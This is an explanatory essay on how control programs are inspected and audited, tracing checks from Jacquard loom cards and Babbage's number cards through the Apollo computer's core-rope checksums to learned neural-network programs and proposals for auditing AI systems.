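# Inspecting and auditing control programs, from punched cards to learned AI systems

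## What inspecting and auditing a control program means

A control program is whatever determines what a machine does next. In an older washing machine it is a slowly turning shaft of shaped discs, or cams, whose bumps open and close the switches for the motor and valves. In a music box it is a barrel of pins, and in a Jacquard loom a chain of punched cards. A modern lift runs on code, and a growing number of machines run on a long table of numbers that a computer produced by working through examples. Gambling regulators use the phrase as a legal term, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* applies it to any software, source language or executable code that affects the result. The definition above is broader and also covers pins and tables of numbers, because they too determine what a machine does next.

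People who must rely on a machine they didn't build may want to read its control program or have someone check it. Inspectability is how well a person can tell from the program itself what the machine will do. Auditability is how well someone other than the maker can check the program against a stated requirement, using evidence that others can recheck. A change that improves one does not necessarily improve the other.

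Election officials who use a machine to scan paper ballots may never see its software, but they can still count the ballots by hand. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG 1.0 vs. VVSG 2.0* (2025) explains that the current federal guidelines, which are voluntary, build on this kind of check by requiring voting systems to be "software independent", meaning that an undetected change in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the vote. The 2005 guidelines allowed such systems but did not require them. A hand count checks the result of only one election, so officials who want the same assurance about the next one have to count again.

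Conversely, a program can be open for everyone to read without anyone having checked it properly. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article by computer scientists and lawyers, gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming error in openly published code. The project's own vetting missed the error, and nobody noticed it for two years. Even the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from what their designers had expected.

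Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define a system as auditable if outsiders can evaluate it systematically against set standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable, though they think transparency helps. Kroll and colleagues are warier of audits from outside. They consider examining only inputs and outputs the weakest available method, and say it often cannot show why two similar inputs were treated differently. Much also depends on what the records contain. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a rule that software must get a user's approval before using a certain tool. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the software obeyed the rule, however many events it records. A system whose workings are hidden can therefore be audited against some requirements but not others.

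### Four questions

An audit of a control program can ask about its identity, its content, its conduct or its changes. Ontario's rules for slot machines, in AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* (AGCO is the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario), provide for all four:

- Identity: is the installed program the approved one? The machine must be able to display the name and version of its critical software, with a short number computed from it, for an inspector to compare with the approved values.
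- Content: what will the program make the machine do? An independent reviewer reads the source code to confirm that nothing alters the outcome after the random draw.
- Conduct: how has it behaved? Testers run statistical tests on the random numbers, and the machine keeps a log of at least its last 100 significant events.
- Change: what is different since the last check? The regulator may order a fresh review of modified code, depending on how many changes there are and how complex.

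These checks cannot replace one another. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation-therapy machine that was put into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle bug let it give unsafe doses, and six accidents and three deaths followed. The faulty program would have passed an identity check because it was the approved one.

No amount of skill can make content checks work for every program. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. A later theorem by H. G. Rice extends this result to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour. Individual programs can still be analysed, especially if programmers wrote them to be checked. Some can even be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated property for every input in a stated range.

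Conduct checks are limited by the number of possible input combinations. A program with only 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion, so a tester who tries a million has covered about a tenth of one percent. This matters most when somebody has planted a back door, a hidden change that affects the program's behaviour only on special inputs known to the attacker.

Change checks matter because every other finding can become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails.

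### Learned or written, fixed or changing

People who worry about modern software tend to confuse how a program was made with how often it changes. An explicit program consists of instructions that somebody wrote, each with an intended meaning. A learned program has details that a training procedure set from examples, demonstrations or rewards. Some programs of each kind stay the same for decades, and others change every day.

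| | Rarely or never changes | Changes often |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A washing machine with a cam timer | An e-mail filter that blocks the senders on a list its operators keep editing |
| Learned | A camera whose face detector the maker trained once, before sale | A search engine that reorders its results according to what people click |

Learning mainly interferes with content checks. Kroll and colleagues point out that a reviewer who reads a learned system's source code sees the training method but not the decision rule it produced. Frequent change makes any check go out of date, even a good one. Some systems update after every query, so a rule is obsolete as soon as its owner discloses it.

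The camera's software is hard to read, but if it never changes, a careful set of tests from the year of its release will still be accurate ten years later. Anybody can read the block list, but what they read may be out of date by next week. Of the three, only the search engine is both hard to read and likely to change, so it is a mistake to treat it as typical of all learned systems.

### One heater, three control programs

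Suppose a heater should switch on below 19 degrees Celsius and stay off otherwise.

A cam can hold a switch closed at temperatures below 19 degrees. A metal coil that unwinds as it warms turns a disc, and the disc's rim is higher along the section that corresponds to those temperatures. While this raised section faces the switch, it holds the switch closed. An inspector can find the setting by looking at where the raised section ends.

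A written rule can do it too: if the temperature T is less than 19, turn the heater on; otherwise turn it off.

The third version is an artificial neuron, which is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results together with a constant, and in the simplest design puts out a 1 if the total is above zero and a 0 if it isn't. Engineers say that the neuron "fires" when it puts out a 1. The adjustable numbers, here taken to include the constant, are its weights. Give the neuron one input, T, multiply it by −2, add 38, and it fires when

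38 − 2T > 0.

At 18 degrees the total is 2 and the heater is on. At 19 the total is exactly zero and the heater is off. Dividing 38 by 2 gives the switching temperature, so the neuron is as readable as the rule. (Its numbers only mean something in relation to each other, though: 380 − 20T would run the heater in just the same way.)

Training can set these numbers automatically, by adjusting the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Suppose training starts with 30 − 2T, which switches at 15 degrees, and uses two examples, in which the heater should be on at 17 degrees and off at 21. At 17 degrees the total is −4, so the neuron wrongly leaves the heater off. A very simple training procedure might add 1 to the constant and try again. After five corrections the formula is 35 − 2T, which gets both examples right, and the procedure stops.

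But 35 − 2T switches at 17.5 degrees, so in a room at 18 the heater would stay off although its owner wanted it on. The learned program fits its examples but not the owner's intention, because neither example covered the range between 17 and 21. The program has only one neuron, so a reader can find the error by dividing 35 by 2.

### From one neuron to thousands

A neural network consists of many such neurons arranged in layers, with each layer taking the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. A modest network might have 20 layers of 100 neurons, with every neuron feeding every neuron in the next layer. It would have 2,000 neurons and 190,000 weights between the layers. At 500 numbers to a page, a 380-page printout would show every one of those weights.

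The printout would be nearly useless for working out what the network does, partly because a signal can take any of 10⁴⁰ routes (100 × 100 × … × 100) from the first layer to the last. Adding one more layer adds 10,000 weights, about 20 pages, and multiplies the number of routes by 100. *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* (Petricek, 2020) treats this growth as one difference from ordinary software, where a new component does not usually multiply the possible paths in this way.

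Another reason is that the individual numbers no longer have a meaning. In the heater, −2 multiplies a temperature, but a weight in the twelfth layer of a network multiplies the output of another neuron, and nobody decided what that output should stand for. Petricek observes that somebody wrote each line of an ordinary program, and that one can in principle find a person who knows, or once knew, why it is there. To account for a single weight, one would have to go back through the entire training process.

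The philosopher Kathleen Creel gives the most useful vocabulary for this in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), which divides transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or set of high-level rules, the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Somebody who has a network's weights and an input can trace every neuron's response and predict the output, at least if the network is small. They still lack functional transparency, because the tracing doesn't show why the answer came out right or how much each neuron contributed.

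Explicit programs can also be hard to read. Climate models accumulate code over the years, including local fixes that make the model run but have no theoretical basis, until the original algorithm is hard to make out. Creel also describes how cosmologists compared two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not known about. Size alone can therefore make a program unreadable, while a learned program as small as the heater's neuron is readable. Large learned programs differ from large explicit ones in that they never had a readable version.

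Run transparency corresponds roughly to the question of conduct, and it can matter even when the code is correct. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody will find that error by reading the program. Creel's larger claim is that the three kinds of transparency can be achieved separately, so an investigator can pursue the one a task needs. She is disagreeing with Paul Humphreys, another philosopher, who had suggested giving up on transparency where opacity cannot be removed and improving such models by trial and error. Her position seems more useful for auditors, who rarely need to understand everything about a machine.

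### Checking a program without reading it

An identity check needs no understanding of the program. The simplest uses a checksum, a short number computed from the program to reveal accidental changes. The heater's neuron consists of the numbers 38 and −2, and a crude checksum would be their sum, 36. If a fault turns the 38 into a 39, the sum no longer matches. Someone tampering with the heater could still pass this check by installing 37 and −1, which also add up to 36 but keep the heater on until the room reaches 37 degrees.

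A cryptographic hash closes that gap because it is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make another program with the same value. For slot-machine programs in conventional read-only memory chips, the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2016) ask for a mechanism that detects at least 99.99 percent of possible media failures, which is a standard for accidental failures. For programs on other kinds of memory, they require a hash of at least 128 bits, to show that every component is an authentic copy of the approved one.

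Hashes work on a file of 190,000 learned weights exactly as they do on a page of code, so an identity check is just as strong for a learned program. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The auditor compares a signed report of the agent's code and configuration with a published value.

Hashes can also protect logs, which are ordinary files that an intruder can rewrite. Nian and colleagues grade log protection on four levels. The first is no protection, and the second is logs that only allow additions. At the third level, a hash links each entry to the next, so altering one entry breaks the links after it. The highest level is logs with digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without trusting the system that produced them.

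Kroll and colleagues take this family of tools furthest. They argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated decision to account. An agency may have good reason to keep its program secret, for instance if tax cheats could exploit it. It can still publish a cryptographic commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. The agency computes from the program a short value, which it prints in a newspaper, and a key, which it keeps. The value reveals nothing about the program. If a court later demands the program and the key, it can confirm that this is the program the agency sealed and that nobody changed it after the applicants were known. The agency could still destroy the key or refuse to hand it over, so the scheme needs a court or regulator to enforce it.

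Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery the United States uses to allot a limited number of visas. Publishing its code would not show that a draw was fair, because an official could rerun the program until it picked the winners he wanted. They want to guarantee "procedural regularity", which means that one set of rules, fixed in advance, applies to every applicant. They concede that this leaves open whether the rules are lawful or wise. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes outside the code.

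## Loom cards and Babbage's number cards

Punched pasteboard cards control the pattern a Jacquard loom weaves, and anyone who knows the code can read the cards by eye. Joseph Marie Jacquard finished the loom in Lyon in the early 1800s, drawing on earlier French devices that used pierced paper and chains of cards. More than 30,000 were running in the city by the time he died in 1834, according to *The Jacquard Machine Analyzed and Explained* (1888), a manual by Posselt, the head of the textile department at a Philadelphia art school.

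### How a card controls the loom

On a loom, the warp threads run lengthwise, and a shuttle carries the weft thread across them, over some and under others. The pattern depends on which warp threads the loom lifts before each pass.

In Jacquard's machine, every warp thread hangs from a hook. If the pattern repeats across the cloth, one hook lifts the matching thread in each repeat. A horizontal needle holds each hook in position above a lifting bar, and a spring pushes the needle outwards. Before each pass of the shuttle, the machine presses a card against the needle tips. Where the card has a hole, the needle passes through and the hook stays above the bar, which lifts it. Elsewhere the card pushes the needle back, so the bar misses the hook and its threads stay down.

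The holes come from a design on squared paper, in which each column stands for a warp thread and each row for one pass of the shuttle. Each row becomes one card. In the manual *Jacquard Weaving and Designing* (1895), the Belfast textile designer Bell follows the first row of a small floral pattern onto its card. The first two squares are empty, so the cutter passes over two positions. The next three are painted and become holes, and the three after that are empty. The pattern is 100 threads wide and 176 rows long, so it takes 176 cards. Workers then number the cut cards and lace them into a chain, which runs over a square block. Each quarter turn of the block brings up the next card.

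An inspector could compare a card with its row of the design square by square. Predicting the cloth from the cards alone was harder, because the result also depended on how the loom was set up. Bell warns that if the cards hang at the front of the loom rather than the back, lettering comes out on the wrong face of the cloth unless somebody reverses it on the design or the cards. If workers thread the yarn from the wrong side, the pattern gets ragged, toothed edges. The cards don't fix the colours either, since the same chain of cards will weave the same figure in whatever thread is on the loom.

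### How the trade checked its cards

In what Bell calls the old method of cutting, one person read the design and called out the holes while a second punched them, sometimes through a perforated plate that kept the holes in line. This let the reader concentrate on the design, but the second person worked from what the reader said, so if the reader skipped a square, the mistake went onto the card. Bell presents this as a way of making cards, not of inspecting them.

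By the 1890s most mills had replaced it with a "piano machine", which one person operated with a finger on each key. A ruler across the design marked the current row, and the cutter moved it one row for each card. Posselt insists that the cutter must never look away from the design to find a key.

The design itself was easier to check, at least in part. Damask tablecloths often use a satin weave, which scatters the points where warp and weft cross so evenly that they don't form visible lines. In a satin that repeats every eight threads, each row of eight squares has one such point. It might move three places to the right with every row, wrapping around to the left at the edge, so that it falls in columns 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3 and 6. Posselt therefore recommends paper with heavy lines around every block of eight by eight squares. All the blocks should then look the same, and a misplaced point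 shows up immediately. On paper with blocks of ten, the weave lines up with the heavy lines only every 40 threads, so the reader has to compare groups of four blocks.

This check works because the reader knows the rule the weave follows. It catches few errors in the outline of a flower, where an extra painted square may look like the artist's choice.

When several looms were to weave the same pattern, mills copied the first set of cards by machine. The copier Posselt describes has 600 punches and a bank of needles like the loom's. It presses each original card against the needles. Where the card is solid, it pushes the needle back, which withdraws a metal stop from above the punch, so the punch rides up without cutting. Where the card has a hole, the stop stays in place and the punch goes through the new card. If a punch stuck in the raised position, its stop couldn't move properly and the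 copy would be wrong, so the makers added a plate that forces all the punches down after every card.

Copying cards by machine removed the risk that a cutter would misread the design when cutting a second set. It also reproduced any mistake in the first set without revealing it. A mill that had checked its original cards could rely on the copies as long as the copier worked.

Bell's figures show how much there was to check. A good cutter could punch 100 to 150 cards an hour, though he says keeping up this pace was laborious. Centre for Computing History's *Jacquard Cards* quotes a weaver whose cutter could finish a card for a 400-hook machine in under a minute. Some complete tablecloths needed over 15,000 cards, which would take over 100 hours to cut at Bell's faster rate and over 150 at the slower one. The copying machines, at 40 to 60 cards a minute, could duplicate such a set in about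 four to six hours.

If each card had 400 positions, a common size, the set held six million decisions about whether to punch a hole. A cutter who made one mistake in every 100,000 would leave 60 in the tablecloth. Reading all the cards carefully would have taken somebody weeks, though any one of them was easy to read.

A correct set of cards could still produce faulty cloth. *Jacquard Machines* (Nelson, 1909), a text for correspondence students, describes machines with two card cylinders that sometimes skipped cards, putting wrong rows into the cloth. Needle tips could bend, raising some hooks that should have stayed down. Cards from a damp storeroom warped, caught on the needles and came off their pegs. Nobody could find faults like these by checking the cards against the design, so weavers also had to watch the loom. On hand looms, a spare needle could help by ringing a bell whenever a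 particular card came round.

### Readable patterns with mistakes in them

Old pattern books are one test of whether easily read programs tend to be correct. By 2005 the compiler of an online archive of weaving patterns had redrawn more than 30,000 of them from old books and manuscripts, and had found a significant number of errors in every source. Thomas Ashenhurst's album of textile designs had mistakes in 240 of its 7,201 patterns, or 3.3 percent, and about 500 more had printing defects. In Donat's *Large Book of Textile Designs*, more than 400 of the 9,021 patterns were wrong, or over 4.4 percent. At least 20 percent of the patterns in P. Falcot's treatise on weaving were wrong.

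These counts are of printed patterns, not cards. A mill could see mistakes in its cards when it wove the cloth, so cards in regular use may well have been more accurate. But the books still contained errors, even though they were written for readers who knew how to interpret every square.

The most common mistakes were at the edges of the pattern, because columns that are adjacent in the cloth can be far apart on the page. The last column of one repeat lies next to the first column of the next, but the two are drawn at opposite ends. In the simplest weave, for example, the weft goes over and under alternate threads. A row of five squares that runs painted, empty, painted, empty, painted looks regular on the page, but when the row repeats, two painted squares meet at the join, and the cloth has a flaw every five threads.

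The compiler found such errors by drawing every pattern at least twice in each direction and looking it over. In 1888 Posselt gave designers much the same advice, telling them to sketch two repeats each way if possible so that any streaks would show. He said most of the streaky cloth on sale was the fault of designers who hadn't made such a sketch.

The compiler also looked for breaks in symmetry and for shapes that didn't follow the apparent rule of the pattern. This is sensible when the designer is dead and left no separate description of the intended pattern, but the counts would have left out any mistake that looked regular and might have included deliberate irregularities.

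Weavers relied on trial and error for ambitious work. A prayer book woven entirely in silk in Lyon in 1886 and 1887 took almost 50 trials to get right. Modern estimates of the number of cards it needed range from 106,000 to 500,000.

### Babbage's engine and its cards

The English mathematician Charles Babbage adopted Jacquard's cards for the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that he designed from the 1830s onwards but never completed. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), he calls the analogy with the loom "nearly perfect". One set of cards would specify which arithmetical operations to perform, and another which columns of number wheels to use. A third kind, the number cards, would hold numerical values.

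But the engine would have been harder to inspect than a loom. A loom normally goes through its cards in a fixed order, so a person who has read the chain knows what comes next. The engine could go back to earlier cards or move on to new ones depending on its results. The Italian scientist Ottaviano Mossotti asked Babbage how this was possible when even the person giving the orders couldn't know in advance when the change should come. Babbage answered that the engine could detect when a number passed through zero. If a column of wheels shows 423 and the engine subtracts 511, the wheels can't display a negative number. They show a long row of nines followed by 12, and the carry off the top of the column moves an arm that can turn the cards to the next set. Someone who reads the cards can see that a calculation will repeat, but may have to work through the numbers to find out how many times.

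Some of those numbers would come from printed tables, which were known to be unreliable. *Automatic Computation* describes a survey, published in 1834, in which Dionysius Lardner found more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of mathematical tables. Corrections could introduce new errors. Babbage writes that comparing a 1792 book of logarithms with a manuscript he had lent the government revealed 19 errors in the book. The *Nautical Almanac* for 1832 printed a list of them, but one of the corrections was wrong. The next year's volume fixed that correction but introduced a new mistake larger than any of the original ones.

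Babbage's remedy was to have the engine compute its own tables and punch them onto cards. He also wanted it to print its results. *The Analytical Engine*, a later description of his plans, explains that copying accurate results by hand could make them unreliable in use.

### The wrong-card test

Suppose the engine needs the logarithm of 2303 during a calculation. It rings a bell and stops. An attendant reads the number on the machine, fetches the card for 2303 from a drawer and puts it in. If the card is right, the engine carries on. Otherwise it rings a louder bell, stops again and displays the words "Wrong tabular number".

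When Babbage described this over breakfast to James MacCullagh, a professor in Dublin, MacCullagh asked why the machine needed to be given the logarithm if it could check whether the logarithm was right. The mathematicians Friedrich Bessel and Carl Jacobi later wondered the same thing.

The answer is that the engine doesn't check the logarithm. Each card carries two numbers side by side:

2303 | 3622939

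The first is the card's index, which shows where it belongs in the table. The second gives the digits after the decimal point in the logarithm, 3.3622939. The engine tests only the index, which it subtracts from the number requested. With the right card, the result is 2303 − 2303 = 0, and the engine accepts the card. If the attendant misreads the number and brings the card for 2330, the result is −27 and the louder bell rings.

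This is an identity check. It takes only one subtraction and catches an attendant who picks up the wrong card, which was probably the most common mistake. But a card with the index 2303 and an incorrect logarithm would pass every time.

One online edition of Babbage's book contains such a card. His code represents each digit with the same number of marks in a column, so a 9 needs nine marks, but the drawing in this edition has only eight rows. The index still reads 2303, but counting the marks for the logarithm gives 3522838, which Babbage's engine would have accepted. Even a simple checksum of the logarithm's digits would have exposed the fault, because they should add up to 34 and those in the drawing add up to 31.

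### Trusting a card because of who made it

Babbage saw no need to test the logarithm because the engine had computed it and punched the card, so he considered it "undoubtedly" correct. This confidence in the card's provenance was justified only if the engine had calculated and punched correctly, and if nobody had since damaged the card or put their own card in the drawer. The subtraction tests none of these conditions.

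People also had to work out what went on the operation cards that the calculation depended on. Menabrea, in *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, had praised the design for removing the constant human intervention that caused errors in earlier calculating machines. Ada Lovelace translated his account into English in 1843 and added long notes. She conceded there that the cards could be wrong even if the mechanism was flawless. She thought this less risky than working out every result by hand, since people would set out only the operations and could use one set of cards for any number of cases.

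The notes provided an example. Babbage worked out the algebra for one of the illustrations, on a sequence called the Bernoulli numbers, to save Lovelace the trouble. She sent it back because she had found what he calls "a grave mistake". Finding the mistake took a reader who understood the mathematics, because an identity check would only have confirmed that this was the working Babbage meant to send.

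Provenance is a better reason to trust a table of logarithms than to trust a learned program. A logarithm has one correct value, and anyone who doubts the card can recalculate it by another method. The learned heater's training procedure worked exactly as specified, but the heater still switched at the wrong temperature. Even with a perfect record of how the weights were produced, no one could have found the problem without also knowing what the owner wanted.

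Babbage did suggest a check on content for the numerical constants in astronomy. Where more than one method of calculation existed, he thought it might be wise to use several and compare the results. He had seen such comparisons reveal disagreements. Of the 49 coefficients that Philippe de Pontécoulant published for the motion of the moon, only 13 agreed with Giovanni Plana's and two with Charles-Eugène Delaunay's. Such disagreements prove that someone is wrong but do not show who. Babbage expected that repeated calculation would eventually become unnecessary, and proposed to continue it only "until frequent practice shall have confirmed our belief in the infallibility of mechanism".

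## The Apollo computer's woven program memory

The computers that guided NASA's Apollo spacecraft to the Moon stored their programs in woven wire. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the computers in the 1960s, and each lunar mission carried two, one in the command module that brought the crew home and one in the lunar module that landed. Their program memory, called core rope, was as fixed as a chain of loom cards. Hall (1972), the computer's principal designer, writes in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* that a finished rope could be altered only by remaking, repairing or destroying it.

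### Wires through cores and around them

A core is a small magnetic ring. A wire stores a 1 where it passes through the ring and a 0 where it goes around it. To read a core, the computer reverses the direction of its magnetism, which sends a pulse down only the wires that pass through it. A second set of wires, laid out identically in every module, carries currents that keep the other cores from flipping.

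Each core served 192 wires, enough for 12 words of 16 bits. Fifteen bits of a word held an instruction or a number. The sixteenth, the parity bit, made the number of 1s in the word odd, so a single wrong bit would make it even and reveal the fault. A module had 512 cores, so it held 512 × 12 = 6,144 words. The computer had six modules, for a total of 36,864 words. It also had a much smaller erasable memory of 2,048 words for numbers that changed during flight.

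Before assembly was complete, a wire through a core was about as easy to see as a hole in a card, but each module had 98,304 places where a wire went either through a core or around it, and the makers encased the cores of flight modules in epoxy. Instead of inspecting the rope by eye, the programmers read a printed listing, typically a stack of paper six inches thick, and used machines to confirm that the rope matched it.

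According to Hall, MIT sent the manufacturer a master tape, from which the factory made two punched tapes, one for weaving and one for checking. A machine read the weaving tape and moved the right core into position, and a worker threaded the wire through it by hand. A tester then compared the finished module with the checking tape. This would find a misplaced wire, but it couldn't find a mistake in the master, since both tapes came from it. The mills that copied Jacquard cards by machine had the same problem.

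### Freezing the program

A module took about eight weeks to make and cost $15,000. The programmers therefore had to stop changing the program months before launch and could not make last-minute corrections.

Hall counts this among the advantages of core rope. He calls the need to rebuild modules "an effective management tool for the control of software changes", and adds that it gave people another incentive to remove errors. He was judging his own design, but he also lists its drawbacks. The delay put pressure on the programmers' schedule, testing was less flexible than the engineers wanted, and the factory had to stay ready until MIT had settled the programs for every mission. During development, engineers plugged simulators with rewritable memory into the rope slots so that, until a program was sent to be woven, they could change a word of it in moments.

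The freeze didn't prevent revisions. Virtual AGC, a volunteer project that collects the old programs and runs them on simulated computers, traces the versions written for the lunar module in its history *Luminary*. For Apollo 13, three releases were made into ropes before a fourth one flew. In Apollo 11's first release, resetting the computer also cleared some of its timers, a long-standing bug that could make later events happen at the wrong moment. MIT fixed it and had new ropes made. Towards the end of the Apollo programme, MIT was more cautious than the rope required. It did not adopt some improvements from an experimental version called Zerlina, although they were demonstrably better, because any change carried a risk.

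The woven memory made changes to the software much easier to track than changes to a program that operators can edit at any time. There were few versions, each had a part number, and changing one part of the program required a new module.

### The bank checksum

The 36,864 words were divided among 36 banks of 1,024. In *Block II AGC Self-Check and Show-Banksum*, Smally (1966) explains how the computer checked them. A routine adds up the words in a bank, starting at the lowest address. It adds 1 to the running total if the total overflows and subtracts 1 if the total falls too far below zero. Two marker words show where the program ends. One extra word, the "bugger word", follows them, and its only purpose is to make the total equal plus or minus the bank number.

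The numbers are octal, so each digit runs from 0 to 7, and five digits cover the 15 bits. The computer makes a number negative by subtracting each digit from 7. The total for bank 5 can therefore be 00005 or 77772, which is minus 5.

Suppose that bank 5 held only three words, leaving out the markers:

00412 + 00320 + 00302 = 01234

This total is too large by 01234 − 00005 = 01227, so the extra word must be −01227. Subtracting each digit from 7 gives 76550. The routine then adds this word to the others:

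01234 + 76550 = 100004

The result has six digits, one too many. The computer's adder takes the 1 from the front and adds it at the other end, which gives 00005. (An extra word of 76536 would have given 77772, and the routine would have accepted that as well.)

Suppose a wire breaks, and the 2 in 00320 reads as a 0. The word becomes 00300 and the total becomes 77764, which is neither of the permitted values. The routine turns on a warning light and stores an error code. In a real rope each wire ran past 512 cores, so a break could spoil hundreds of words. The computer ran this check as part of a larger self-test whenever no more urgent job was waiting.

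The check can also reveal a module in the wrong slot, because its banks will add up to the numbers for its correct slot. The check works only if enough of the program still runs to perform it, since the check routine was also woven into the rope.

A module made for a different mission is harder to detect, because every version of bank 5 adds up to plus or minus 5. The engineers had a second routine for this, which displayed its results. An astronaut or technician typed a command, and the computer showed the total for the first bank, the bank's number and the extra word. Another command brought up the next bank. The extra word depends on everything else in the bank, so it usually changes when the program does. Hall, discussing an earlier model with 24 banks, thought it very unlikely that the ropes for two missions would share all 24 extra words.

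Smally expected the display to be most useful for restoring people's confidence in the computer and for confirming that it contained the right modules for the mission. The second use works if the inspector checks all the banks. The version of the lunar module's program that flew on Apollo 11 differed from the first release in only one bank, so someone who checked only a few would probably have mistaken one version for the other.

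Smally also claims, too strongly, that adding up the banks "essentially guarantees" that the rope's contents are correct. If the first two words in the example change places, each with its parity bit, the total is still 00005, but the computer will carry out its instructions in the wrong order. Someone could also hide one change by making another that balances it, as with the heater's crude checksum. But MIT was mainly guarding against broken wires and mixed-up modules, and two faults are unlikely to cancel out by accident.

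A more serious limit is that the extra word is chosen to fit whatever program the engineers sent to be woven, including its mistakes. Luminary 96, an early version of the Apollo 11 landing program, had two wrong constants in its astronomical data, but its banks still added up correctly because the extra words were chosen with those constants included. The check also missed the timer bug in Apollo 11's first release. Babbage's test of his number cards had the same weakness.

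### Steering a fixed program

In February 1971, about three hours before Apollo 14's lunar module was due to start its descent, mission control noticed a false signal that the abort button had been pressed. According to IEEE Spectrum, a loose ball of solder was floating inside the switch and shorting it out. *Day 5, part 3* (Woods, Feist and colleagues, 2020) transcribes the conversation in which Houston asked the crew to call up the suspect bit on the computer's display. Tapping the panel cleared the signal, but it came back. The signal did no harm in orbit, but during the descent it would have made the computer break off the landing and return to orbit.

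Don Eyles, a programmer at MIT, had written most of the landing software, including the code that monitored the button. He recalls walking to a nearby office to consult a listing of the exact program on board (*In Their Own Words*). Nobody could rewire the rope, but the program read some of its settings from erasable memory, and the astronauts could change those settings by typing.

According to *Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009), a routine checked a setting called LETABORT four times a second and, if it allowed aborts, checked for the signal from the button. Eyles first thought of switching LETABORT off. But the ignition routine switched it back on 0.2 seconds after the engine started, so a stray signal could still have ended the landing before the crew could retype the command.

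The abort routine also read a memory location that held the number of the program currently running. If the number was that of an abort program, such as 71, the routine did not start another. So if the crew wrote 71 there before ignition, the computer would ignore the abort button, even though it was running program 63, the first phase of the landing.

Unfortunately, other routines used the same number. The ignition routine checked for 63 before raising the engine to full thrust, 26 seconds into the burn, and letting the guidance program take over. The navigation routine checked for it when using the landing radar to correct its altitude estimate. It was supposed to correct none of the difference between the two at 50,000 feet and 35 percent of it by 10,000 feet. If it didn't find 63, it would apply the full 35 percent at high altitude and give the crew a rough ride.

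The final procedure dealt with each of these effects:

1. Before ignition, Edgar Mitchell, the lunar module pilot, entered 71 as the number of the current program.
2. The engine lit as usual. After 26 seconds Alan Shepard, the commander, raised it to full thrust by hand.
3. Mitchell set the flag that allowed the guidance program to steer, switched LETABORT off and changed the program number back to 63.
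4. Shepard moved his throttle to minimum, which left the computer in control of the engine.

The computer part took 61 keystrokes. Shepard was two seconds late with the throttle, but the landing succeeded. While LETABORT was off, the abort button would not have worked in a real emergency either, so Mitchell would have had to type another sequence before the computer could start an abort.

Bank checksums taken before and after the procedure would have been identical, because none of the 36,864 words in the rope had changed. Someone who inspected only the rope would have concluded that the abort button worked. They would also have needed the current contents of the erasable memory to predict what the computer would do, so that memory is part of the control program too.

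Engineers regularly used this. They wrote a catalogue of "erasable-memory programs" for both spacecraft, which made the computer do things its original programs weren't designed to do. These ranged from changing one flag to running elaborate sequences of logic. A wrong value could also make a correctly woven program fail. On Apollo 5, an uncrewed test in 1968, the computer shut down the lunar module's descent engine within seconds because its thrust was building up too slowly. Shortly before the flight, planners had decided to let fuel into the engine later than usual because they suspected a leaky valve. Nobody told the programmers, who could easily have lengthened the time the computer waited before checking the thrust.

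Apollo 14 is also good evidence for the value of a readable program. Eyles saw the basic solution as soon as he looked at the listing, with only a few hours to spare. Although he had written the code, he still needed a couple of simulated landings to get the details right, and engineers tested the procedure again before the crew used it. Reading the abort routine showed how to disable it but didn't reveal every other routine that relied on the same number.

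### Reading the ropes decades later

steve.blog's *Reading out the Rope Cores from my LM AGC* (2024), by the owner of one of the surviving computers, says that NASA never saved a copy of the Apollo software. Several printed listings survive anyway, because programmers such as Eyles kept them, and the MIT Museum has one of Apollo 11's landing program. Other versions survive only as ropes. The engineer Mike Stewart helped to restore an Apollo computer and used it to read some of them. When the computer went back to its owner, he built a reader from scratch, as Hackaday's *Saving Apollo by Decoding Core Rope* (2023) describes.

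The recovered programs include Aurora 88, which tested the lunar module's systems, and Corona 261, which flew on an uncrewed mission in 1966. Stewart read their modules and translated the words back into the language the programmers had used. He could do this because the computer's designers gave every instruction a fixed meaning. The translation can be checked mechanically by turning it back into bits, which must exactly match those in the rope.

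But a rope contains none of the names or comments that explain the code in a listing. The setting that permits aborts is called LETABORT in a listing, but in the rope it is only an address and a bit position. The Virtual AGC project warns that all the labels and comments in its versions of Aurora 88 and Corona 261 are approximate. The restorers took them from related programs where they could and made up the rest. The rope can't be used to check their guesses, because changing a comment doesn't change any of the bits.

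In Creel's terms, the ropes preserved the programs' structural transparency, but the restorers had to rebuild much of the functional transparency. They could do this because they knew related programs whose authors had explained them.

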